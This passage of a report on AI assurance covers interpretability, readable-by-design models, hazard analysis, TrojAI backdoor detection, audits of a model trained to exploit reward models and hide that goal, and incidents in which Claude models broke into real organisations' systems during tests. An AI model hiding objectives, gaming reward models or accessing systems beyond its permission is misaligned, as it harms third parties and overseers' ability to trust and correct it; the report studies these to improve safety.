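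Reactions to the essay were divided, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic expectations. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

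Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements that partly answer Potts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

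That comparison is easy. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and its description wrongly flags 5% of the others, the description will give about 50 false alarms for every correct one. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's activations from its description and put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

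*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token when the same 2.9% rise in error was allowed. In every family of ordinary models (those without a router), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
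|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the 286,000 neurons for a single token in the largest Gemma model. AI agents can read them faster, but people then have to trust the agents. The study does not test whether each neuron has one main function, but inneratom-ai plans to test this next.

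Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found more support for Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

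Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* reports that neurons chosen to detect harmful text do so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's experience with autoencoders was similar. All these measurements come from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

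Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that a person can label. Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings anyone understands, which includes how hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons combine to produce an answer. In the Dallas example, finding a feature for Texas was the easier part. The explanation came from showing what activated that feature and how it affected the answer.

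Even if Cammarata's figure is correct, it leaves a gap that matters for security. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2–4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. A backdoor could be among them, or in a combination of neurons that each have a harmless label. The result for InceptionV1 is more encouraging. With the same amount of data and the same number of weights, the last layer was either hard or easy to interpret depending on the architecture, which developers choose. In this case, they had changed it to help the deeper layers learn, without trying to make them easier to interpret.

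## Models built so that their decisions can be read

The retrained InceptionV1 became easier to interpret by accident. Some researchers design models to be interpretable from the start, by restricting a model's form so that a person can follow how it reaches each decision. People then don't have to rely on a separate explanation method that might be wrong. The restriction can make the model less accurate, though how much less depends heavily on the task.

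### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known argument for this approach, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to building a black box and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

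An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

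Rudin's alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS found them by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

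With *λ* = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Anyone can work out what a model this small will do for every combination of age, sex and record. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But a team still needs data to find out how often the rules are wrong, and two equally accurate models may both be poor.

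DARPA's explainable-AI programme started from the apparent trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. Rudin points out that the graph DARPA used to illustrate this trade-off was not based on data and had no units on its axes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting its results, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

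Rudin also has a theory of why simple, accurate models should be common. A finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, so many different models come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model, although finding that model may take a lot of computing and expert time.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. An assurance team could adopt this weaker rule without waiting for a law, and would learn how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

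### Images need named parts first

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. The standard reply is that photographs and text do not come in this form, and that neural networks are far better at handling them. Nobody can recognise a wolf with three rules about pixel values. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can make the networks themselves more interpretable.

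One design, by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, adds a "prototype layer" to the end of an image classifier. During training, this layer picks out pieces of training photographs that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and chooses a label from the weighted sum of these similarities. The similarities are therefore part of the decision, rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

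If a wolf classifier of this type relied on snow, its wolf prototypes might well include a patch of snow, which a developer could spot before deployment. But the earlier layers, which determine which patches count as similar, are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. A user who sees that the model matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's throat can't tell whether the match was based on colour, texture or lighting.

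### Correcting an attribute

A concept bottleneck model divides the decision into two steps, with named attributes in between:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *h*(*c*)

A neural network *g* turns the input *x* into a list of attribute scores *c*. A second, usually simpler model *h* uses only those scores to choose the label *y*. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify birds.

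Suppose a model for satellite photographs scores two attributes, "four engines" and "high wing", and labels an aircraft a heavy transport if

0.7 × (four engines) + 0.3 × (high wing) > 0.5

In one photograph a shadow hides two of the engines, and the network gives scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The total is 0.41, so the model does not call the aircraft a heavy transport. An analyst who can make out four engines changes the first score to 1, which raises the total to 0.97 and changes the label. With an ordinary classifier, the analyst could only overrule the answer.

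The weakness of the design is leakage, in which an attribute score carries information unrelated to its name. Developers often train both steps together to make the final label as accurate as possible, which rewards the network for passing along any useful information. For example, it might learn to score "four engines" as 0.91 when a four-engined aircraft is parked on sand and 0.94 when it is on tarmac. A person would read both scores as "four engines", but the second step can use the difference to help identify the aircraft, because certain types are usually parked on sand. Ten scores with two decimal places can distinguish about 10²⁰ cases, compared with at most 1,024 for ten yes-or-no attributes, so they can carry much more hidden information.

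Leakage undermines both benefits of the model. The attributes no longer fully explain the label, and an analyst who corrects a score to 1 also erases the extra information in its decimals, so the label may change for the wrong reason. Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each attribute, or by training the two steps separately. Either can lower accuracy, because the leaked information helped predict the label.

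### Training a network through a program

Neurosymbolic systems also use a network to predict named attributes, but they then apply explicit rules or an ordinary program to those attributes to reach a decision. This makes training harder. If a program checks whether an aircraft has four engines, small changes in the network's predictions don't change the program's output, so there is no gradient to pass back to the network.

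Some frameworks, such as Scallop from the University of Pennsylvania, avoid this by requiring developers to write the rules in a logic language that software can differentiate. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method from the same university that can use any program. Its developers call it ISED, after its four steps: infer, sample, estimate and descend.

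In a hypothetical aircraft classifier, the network first infers probabilities for each attribute. For one training photograph it might give 0.4 to four engines and 0.6 to two, and 0.9 to a high wing and 0.1 to a low one. ISED then samples combinations of attributes according to these probabilities and runs the program on each to see which label comes out:

| Sampled attributes | Program's label | Probability |
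|---|---|---|
| Two engines, high wing | Light transport | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Four engines, high wing | Heavy transport | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Two engines, low wing | Small airliner | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Four engines, low wing | Large airliner | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

If several combinations led to the same label, ISED would add their probabilities. This gives an estimated probability for each label. Suppose the correct label is "heavy transport", which has only 0.36. That figure comes from multiplying the network's outputs, so the software can differentiate it without any information about the program. Raising the probability of four engines by 0.01 would raise the figure by 0.009. The last step adjusts the network's weights to raise the figure. The training data need only the final label, so nobody has to record the number of engines in each photograph.

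Sampling works well when there are few combinations. To learn to add sixteen handwritten digits, ISED has to find useful samples among 10¹⁶ combinations. With 1,600 samples per training example, it reached 8% accuracy, while a method designed for such problems reached 84%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also tested ISED on photographs of leaves from eleven plant species. The network predicts a leaf's shape, edge and texture, and a decision tree uses these to name the species. This version was right 82% of the time, and a version that used GPT-4 instead of the decision tree was right 80% of the time. The GPT-4 version shows that the method is flexible, but it is less readable because a user can see the three attributes but not the rule that connects them to the species.

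### What 24 extra errors buy

PNNL applied ISED to a problem closer to its national security work, identifying aircraft in images. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) compares ISED models with standard neural networks at this task on two image collections.

| Image collection | Standard network | ISED model | Extra errors per 1,000 images |
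|---|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 92.1% | 89.7% | 24 |
| MTARSI | 92.5% | 91.1% | 14 |

Ly and colleagues call the ISED model's accuracy slightly lower than the standard network's, but the difference looks larger when measured by errors. On RarePlanes, the ISED model mislabels 103 images in 1,000, 30% more than the standard network's 79. On MTARSI, it mislabels 19% more.

In return, a user can trace a wrong label to the attribute that the network got wrong. An analyst who sees "two engines" beside a photograph of a four-engined aircraft knows at once that the network miscounted the engines. The developers can also sort the network's 103 errors by attribute. If most come from miscounted engines, they have found a failure mode and know what kind of photographs to collect.

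Human review could make up for the ISED model's lower accuracy. If reviewers corrected 24 of its 103 errors, fewer than one in four, and spoiled no correct labels, it would match the standard network. Counting engines is easier for reviewers than recognising aircraft types. But reviewers could also catch some of the standard network's errors, and someone has to decide which images to check. In an automated system with no reviewer, the 24 extra errors have no compensating benefit until the developers use what they learn to improve the model.

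Attributes are also useful for aircraft that are too rare to test. If the rules are right and the network gets each of five attributes wrong in at most 1% of images, the final label can be wrong in at most 5%, even if the mistakes tend to occur together. This reasoning saves no work for common aircraft. By the 3/*p* rule, a team can support the 5% claim directly with 60 error-free trials, whereas each 1% claim needs 300. A new type with no photographs can't be tested directly, but a description of its wings and engines may be enough to add it to the rules. PNNL's researchers built software that produces the list of attributes for each type and the model's design from plain-language descriptions. The team would still have to assume that the network identifies attributes as accurately on the new aircraft as on familiar ones.

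All of this depends on the attributes meaning what their names suggest. ISED prevents one form of leakage, since the program receives only a definite value such as "four engines", not the decimals. But when the training data contain only final labels, the network can use an attribute for some other purpose as long as the rules still produce the right answer. A team that wants to rely on the traces should therefore have people label the attributes in a sample of images and compare the network's values with those labels.

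### When rules cost accuracy and when they help

PNNL had already studied this question more broadly in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), which compared ordinary networks with Scallop systems built on the same type of network. The table gives the Scallop system's best result on each task, which slightly overstates its performance because the researchers tried several settings.

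| Task | Ordinary network | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.8% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Decide whether a line joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Recognise animals and vehicles in small photographs | 77.2% | 71.5% |

Models built to be readable are not always less accurate. Built-in rules help greatly when they are exactly right and hard to learn from examples. Addition is such a case, because the sum depends only on the digits. A system given the rules of addition only has to recognise digits, while an ordinary network has to learn arithmetic from totals, some of which are rare in the training data.

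Rules hurt performance when the attributes leave out something that matters. For the small photographs, Richards and colleagues described ten classes of object using eleven concepts, such as "is transportation" and "has wheels". An aeroplane in flight has its wheels retracted, so the description doesn't fit the picture. An ordinary network can use any visual clue in the image. The aircraft results probably fall between these extremes, since wings and engines are visible from above but don't capture all the differences between types.

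The gap in the leaf result is too small to show which model is better. If the test set had 110 images, as in the Pennsylvania study, 1.3 points is one or two leaves. In that study, the version with GPT-4 beat an ordinary network by almost four points on the same collection. Differences this small may have more to do with how well each team trained its comparison network.

The dots-and-line task shows both the value of readable attributes and how they can go wrong. The network was supposed to mark where the dots and line segments were, and the rules would then work out whether the segments connected the dots. When the researchers plotted the marks, they did not match the picture. The network had learned to use the same fixed arrangement for every image and to give its answer by switching a single dot on or off. The researchers could not have told this from its accuracy, which was 73%. The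 rules did not prevent the shortcut, but the researchers could find it because the design produced marks they could plot.

Readable systems were not reliably more secure either. When an attacker made small changes to the input, the ordinary network lost 99% of its accuracy at adding five digits, while the system with rules lost 10–11%. With spoken words, the ordinary network lost 66% and the system with rules lost 81–87%. On the dots-and-line task, the system with rules lost almost all its accuracy.

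### DARPA's bet on rules

DARPA's programme on Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) tests whether this approach can support military autonomy. DARPA's *ANSR* page gives two reasons for the programme. Developers can now find defects in machine-learning models faster, but the only repair is retraining, which may not remove the defect. Guards can keep a system safe when its model fails, but if they are triggered too often, the mission fails. DARPA's hypothesis is that a model able to use background knowledge and explicit reasoning will cope better with new situations and provide evidence for its assurance.

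DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams that would do the work. The programme's budget totalled about $47 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2026, according to figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). Annual funding fell from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026, which Forecast International attributes to a reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end.

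So far, little public evidence supports the hypothesis. DARPA's page reports no results. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, an undated project page, says the claimed advantages "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote their report in support of ANSR, would still rely mainly on guards.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a drone system that uses a neural network to turn the camera's view into a map of labelled regions, and Scallop rules to decide where it is safe to land. Experts can change the rules without retraining the network, and the system records which rules led to each decision. In 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with the real hardware connected to a simulation, it assessed landing sites more robustly than small learned models did.

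Its main weakness is the network. If the network labels a pond as grass, the rules will approve the pond, and the record of the decision will show no fault in the reasoning. DARPA's newer CLARA programme has the same problem. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives "don't target if too close to school bus" as an example of a safeguard to build into a model. Anyone can read and approve that rule, but it works only if the system recognises the bus.

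CLARA also aims to eliminate the loss of accuracy. Grosof, who manages the programme, requires the teams developing its new methods to make their systems fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing methods. PNNL's aircraft models would miss that target because they made 30% more errors than a standard network on RarePlanes. The results on sums of five digits would easily meet it, so whether the teams succeed will depend largely on which tasks they choose.

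### Language models with most of their connections removed

Language has no obvious list of attributes to put in the middle, so researchers have tried to make the network's own calculation simpler. Barez and colleagues list several methods of this kind under "interpretability by design", including weight-sparse training. This makes nearly all the weights zero, so each node has only a few connections to trace, whereas a node in an ordinary network takes input from every node in the layer before it. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, leave the original network unchanged and try to untangle its activations afterwards.

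In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. For each task they studied, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

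One circuit closes quotation marks in Python, where a piece of text must end with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. An early neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention component finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow every connection in this circuit, which has no unexplained error nodes like those in the Dallas graph.

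The drawback is far greater than in the aircraft study. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. A laboratory that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can't afford that increase. The method is more plausible for a small model with one narrow job, such as checking a larger model's output.

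## Finding the ways a system fails

A claim that a system fails at most once in 200 uses covers only the failures that somebody thought to count. An assurance team therefore needs a list of failure modes before it can measure how often each occurs. It can find some by reasoning about how people will use the system and others by searching the model for faults, but some become known only after the system has done damage.

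### Asking which outputs would be unsafe

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists failure mode and effects analysis among the basic tools of safety engineering. Engineers using it ask how each part of a system could break and what would follow. This works well when accidents start with a broken part, but many don't. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all meet their requirements.

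In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. The team then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For every control action, the team asks when it would be unsafe, then works out how each unsafe action could come about.

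Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied STPA to a face recognition system used in criminal justice and to the scores that many US states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they write or fill a prescription. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues confirmed in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) that 26 states and the District of Columbia, or possibly 27 states, used a machine-learning score of this kind.

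 The score is a single output, but it can be unsafe in several ways. STPA's four standard questions, put to a warning about a patient, might produce answers like these:

| Question | Example of an unsafe outcome |
|---|---|
| What if there is no warning? | A doctor prescribes opioids to a patient who is close to an overdose |
| What if there is a warning? | A patient in severe pain loses effective treatment |
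| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The pharmacist sees it after handing over the drugs |
| What if it is too strong or too weak? | The doctor drops the patient instead of lowering the dose |

An earlier paper on the same case, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022), reports that in two weeks the team listed about 30 losses, grouped them into five, and listed ten hazards. The team found seven main control loops, examined two of them, and identified 13 unsafe control actions.

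The first steps produced the most important finding. States had adopted the scores largely to prevent overdoses, but the model was trained to predict drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. These goals can conflict, because a patient refused treatment because of a high score may turn to something more dangerous. Diversion and opioid prescribing had fallen nationally as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths had kept rising. Those figures don't show that the scores caused any deaths, and Jatho and colleagues claim only that the figures don't rule it out. Testing the model's accuracy could not have revealed this risk, because a model that predicted diversion perfectly would carry the same risk.

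The team had no access to the real scoring system or its data and worked from manuals, legal documents and published research. Being able to work this way is an advantage early in a project, when there is no model to test, but it also makes the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Jatho and colleagues credit a sociologist on the team with improving both analyses, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive work that needs experts.

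STPA can supply the first part of an assurance claim, the behaviour to avoid, but it doesn't estimate likelihood, so the rate has to come from elsewhere. Even the behaviour to avoid can be hard to state when the requirement is only implicit in the training data. Kroll and Berzins (2022) also raise this difficulty in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

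People who work with the system can also turn a tolerable output into a failure. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) examine each point where information passes between a person and a machine. They ask how often the output is acceptable, whether the bad outputs form a pattern, whether the same input always gets the same response, and how much a small change in the input affects the response. They also ask how the system handles uncertainty and whether it degrades gradually near the edge of its operational design domain.

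The example is a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, a busy controller may not understand it in time. The controller might then follow it blindly, or learn to ignore the assistant even when it is right. The example shows how to trace a failure through a team, but it doesn't show whether the method finds failures that other methods miss.

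### Grouping the errors

The obvious way to find how an existing model fails is to look for patterns in its mistakes. A tester needs a set of inputs with known answers, the model's outputs, and some description of each input, such as the time and place of a photograph. The tester can then use the descriptions to list the groups of inputs on which the model does unusually badly.

Suppose an aircraft classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 images, an error rate of 8%. If 30 of those errors come from the 50 images taken in low sun, the error rate is 60% for those images and about 5% for the rest. The overall rate would be misleading for anyone who plans to use the classifier at dawn.

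PNNL's *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* aims to identify as many failure modes as possible. Its tools are for model users, who examine inputs and outputs rather than parameters. One of them, ErrFilter, lets an analyst filter a test set by properties of the inputs and predictions at the same time. PNNL applied it to models that classify deceptive news from the text and images of Twitter posts, and found that each type of misinformation had its own pattern of errors. Another tool, CrossCheck, compares several models and can show whether they make the same mistakes as people.

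A search through many groups will also find some that look bad only by chance. If a classifier has a true error rate of 8% everywhere and a tester divides 4,000 images into 200 groups of 20, about four of those groups will have a measured error rate of 25% or more. The tester needs new images from each suspicious group to distinguish a failure mode from chance.

The search also depends on the descriptions. If nobody recorded the height of the sun, software can still group images that produce similar activations, but a person then has to work out what the images in a poorly performing group have in common. And grouping can't find errors that the test set doesn't contain. PNNL's Operational Validation tool partly addresses this by having users label a small sample of data from real use, which it uses to estimate the model's performance on the rest.

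### Removing the suspected feature

When a model does badly on a group of inputs, the feature they share suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. Images taken in low sun, for example, may also be blurrier or come from a different camera. A team can test a suspected shortcut, such as the snow behind the wolf, by changing only that feature and comparing the model's outputs.

Suppose a team suspects that a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass behind them. The team takes 200 photographs of cows in fields, 190 of which the classifier labels correctly, and replaces the grass with sand. The classifier now labels only 120 correctly. Some of the extra errors could come from the editing, since pasted backgrounds leave odd edges, so the team also makes a control set in which it replaces the grass with different grass. If the classifier labels 186 of those correctly, editing accounts for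 about four of the 70 extra errors and the change from grass to sand for the other 66.

When removing a feature from an image doesn't change the classifier's output, the result is weaker evidence than when it does. If the classifier can recognise a cow from either the grass or a fence, removing only one may change nothing, and a team that tests each separately would wrongly conclude that it uses neither. Removing both together would catch this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. The team must also suspect a feature before testing it, and an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that nobody is likely to suspect.

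### What TrojAI found about backdoors

An attacker who can alter the training data of a network intrusion detector could plant a backdoor that makes it ignore any traffic containing a certain pattern. IARPA announced a programme on this problem, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), in 2019 and published its results in January 2026.

The research teams built detectors that estimate the probability that a finished model contains a backdoor. The teams usually had no access to the model's original training data, as is the case for an organisation that buys or downloads a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen. In early rounds the teams received many clean and poisoned models to learn from, but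 in some later rounds they received only one of each.

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model is poisoned, its penalty is

−ln *p* if the model is poisoned, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

The penalty for calling a clean model 60% likely to be poisoned is 0.92, while the penalty for calling it 99% likely is 4.6. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, which didn't help them tell poisoned models from clean ones. The programme therefore switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

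Two approaches stood out. The first, weight analysis, never runs the model. Software calculates statistics such as the largest weight and the spread of weights in each layer, and a classifier learns which values are typical of poisoned models. One team's results over seven rounds show how unevenly this worked:

| Models under test | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
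| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the last round, the detector ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was higher than 0.69, the value it would have had if it gave a probability of 50% every time. Some of its mistakes must therefore have been very confident, and its probabilities were misleading if taken at face value.

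Weight analysis was worse at detecting backdoors in larger models. A small network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one changes the weights noticeably. A large network with an easy task can spread the backdoor over many small changes. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, which may explain part of the decline. Detection was much easier with the original clean version of a model, because the software could examine only what had changed.

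The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a simple version for images, software searches for a pattern *t* that minimises

average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*\*) + *λ* × (size of *t*)

Here *f*(*x* + *t*) is the model's output for an image *x* with the pattern added, and *L* measures how far that output is from a chosen label *y*\*. In most clean models, only a large pattern can push many different images to the same label. If a very small pattern can do this, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider searching for such patterns arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

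Clean models can fail this check too. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to a small patch of green much as a poisoned one responds to its trigger. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". These weaknesses make it harder to prove that someone tampered with a model, but a team assuring the model should still want to find them, because an attacker can exploit them just as he can exploit planted ones.

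Detectors built for one type of model often failed on another, and adapting them took significant work. Backdoors were hardest to detect in language models. Software can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves towards the target, but text can't be changed in such small steps, and there are far too many possible phrases to try. Researchers have also planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as "a security crisis" and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

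Even a detector with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the models it flags. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 might catch 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 12% of clean ones. If five in every 1,000 models on a download site are poisoned, it would flag about four of them along with 119 clean ones. A buyer could still use it to decide which models to examine more closely. But the 88% applies only to backdoors like those the programme planted, and an attacker could invent another kind.

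### Looking for a hidden objective

A model can also have an objective that affects its behaviour without a particular trigger. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether auditors could find one. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

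Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell which of them mattered, and the result is weaker support for white-box access than it looks. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a 25% chance that it would be this one.

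*AuditBench*, a larger benchmark published in 2026 by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, makes the case for white-box methods look weaker. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, apparently because a tool can produce useful evidence that the agent doesn't use well.

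The two results are compatible. People with weeks of experience in interpretability may get more from a sparse autoencoder than an agent does, and access to training data may have decided the outcome of the 2025 experiment. For assurance, the main advantage of a benchmark with 56 models is that researchers can measure how often an auditing method misses a behaviour. That rate applies only to planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than those that develop by accident. The difficulty also depends heavily on how researchers plant them. Models that learned a behaviour from written descriptions of it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples.

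### When Claude models attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest dated to April.

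The models' exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

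In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this in their chains of thought. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' account of their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing.

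Anthropic measured the bias directly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise signs that a system was real, but something about the situation affected how it read them.

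Other experiments changed the model's input to see whether its behavior changed, much like replacing the grass behind a cow in a photo. The researchers edited a transcript shortly before a harmful action, reran the model from that point many times, and counted how often it still took the action.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | At one decision point, it acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted about as often |
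| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that a system was real | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
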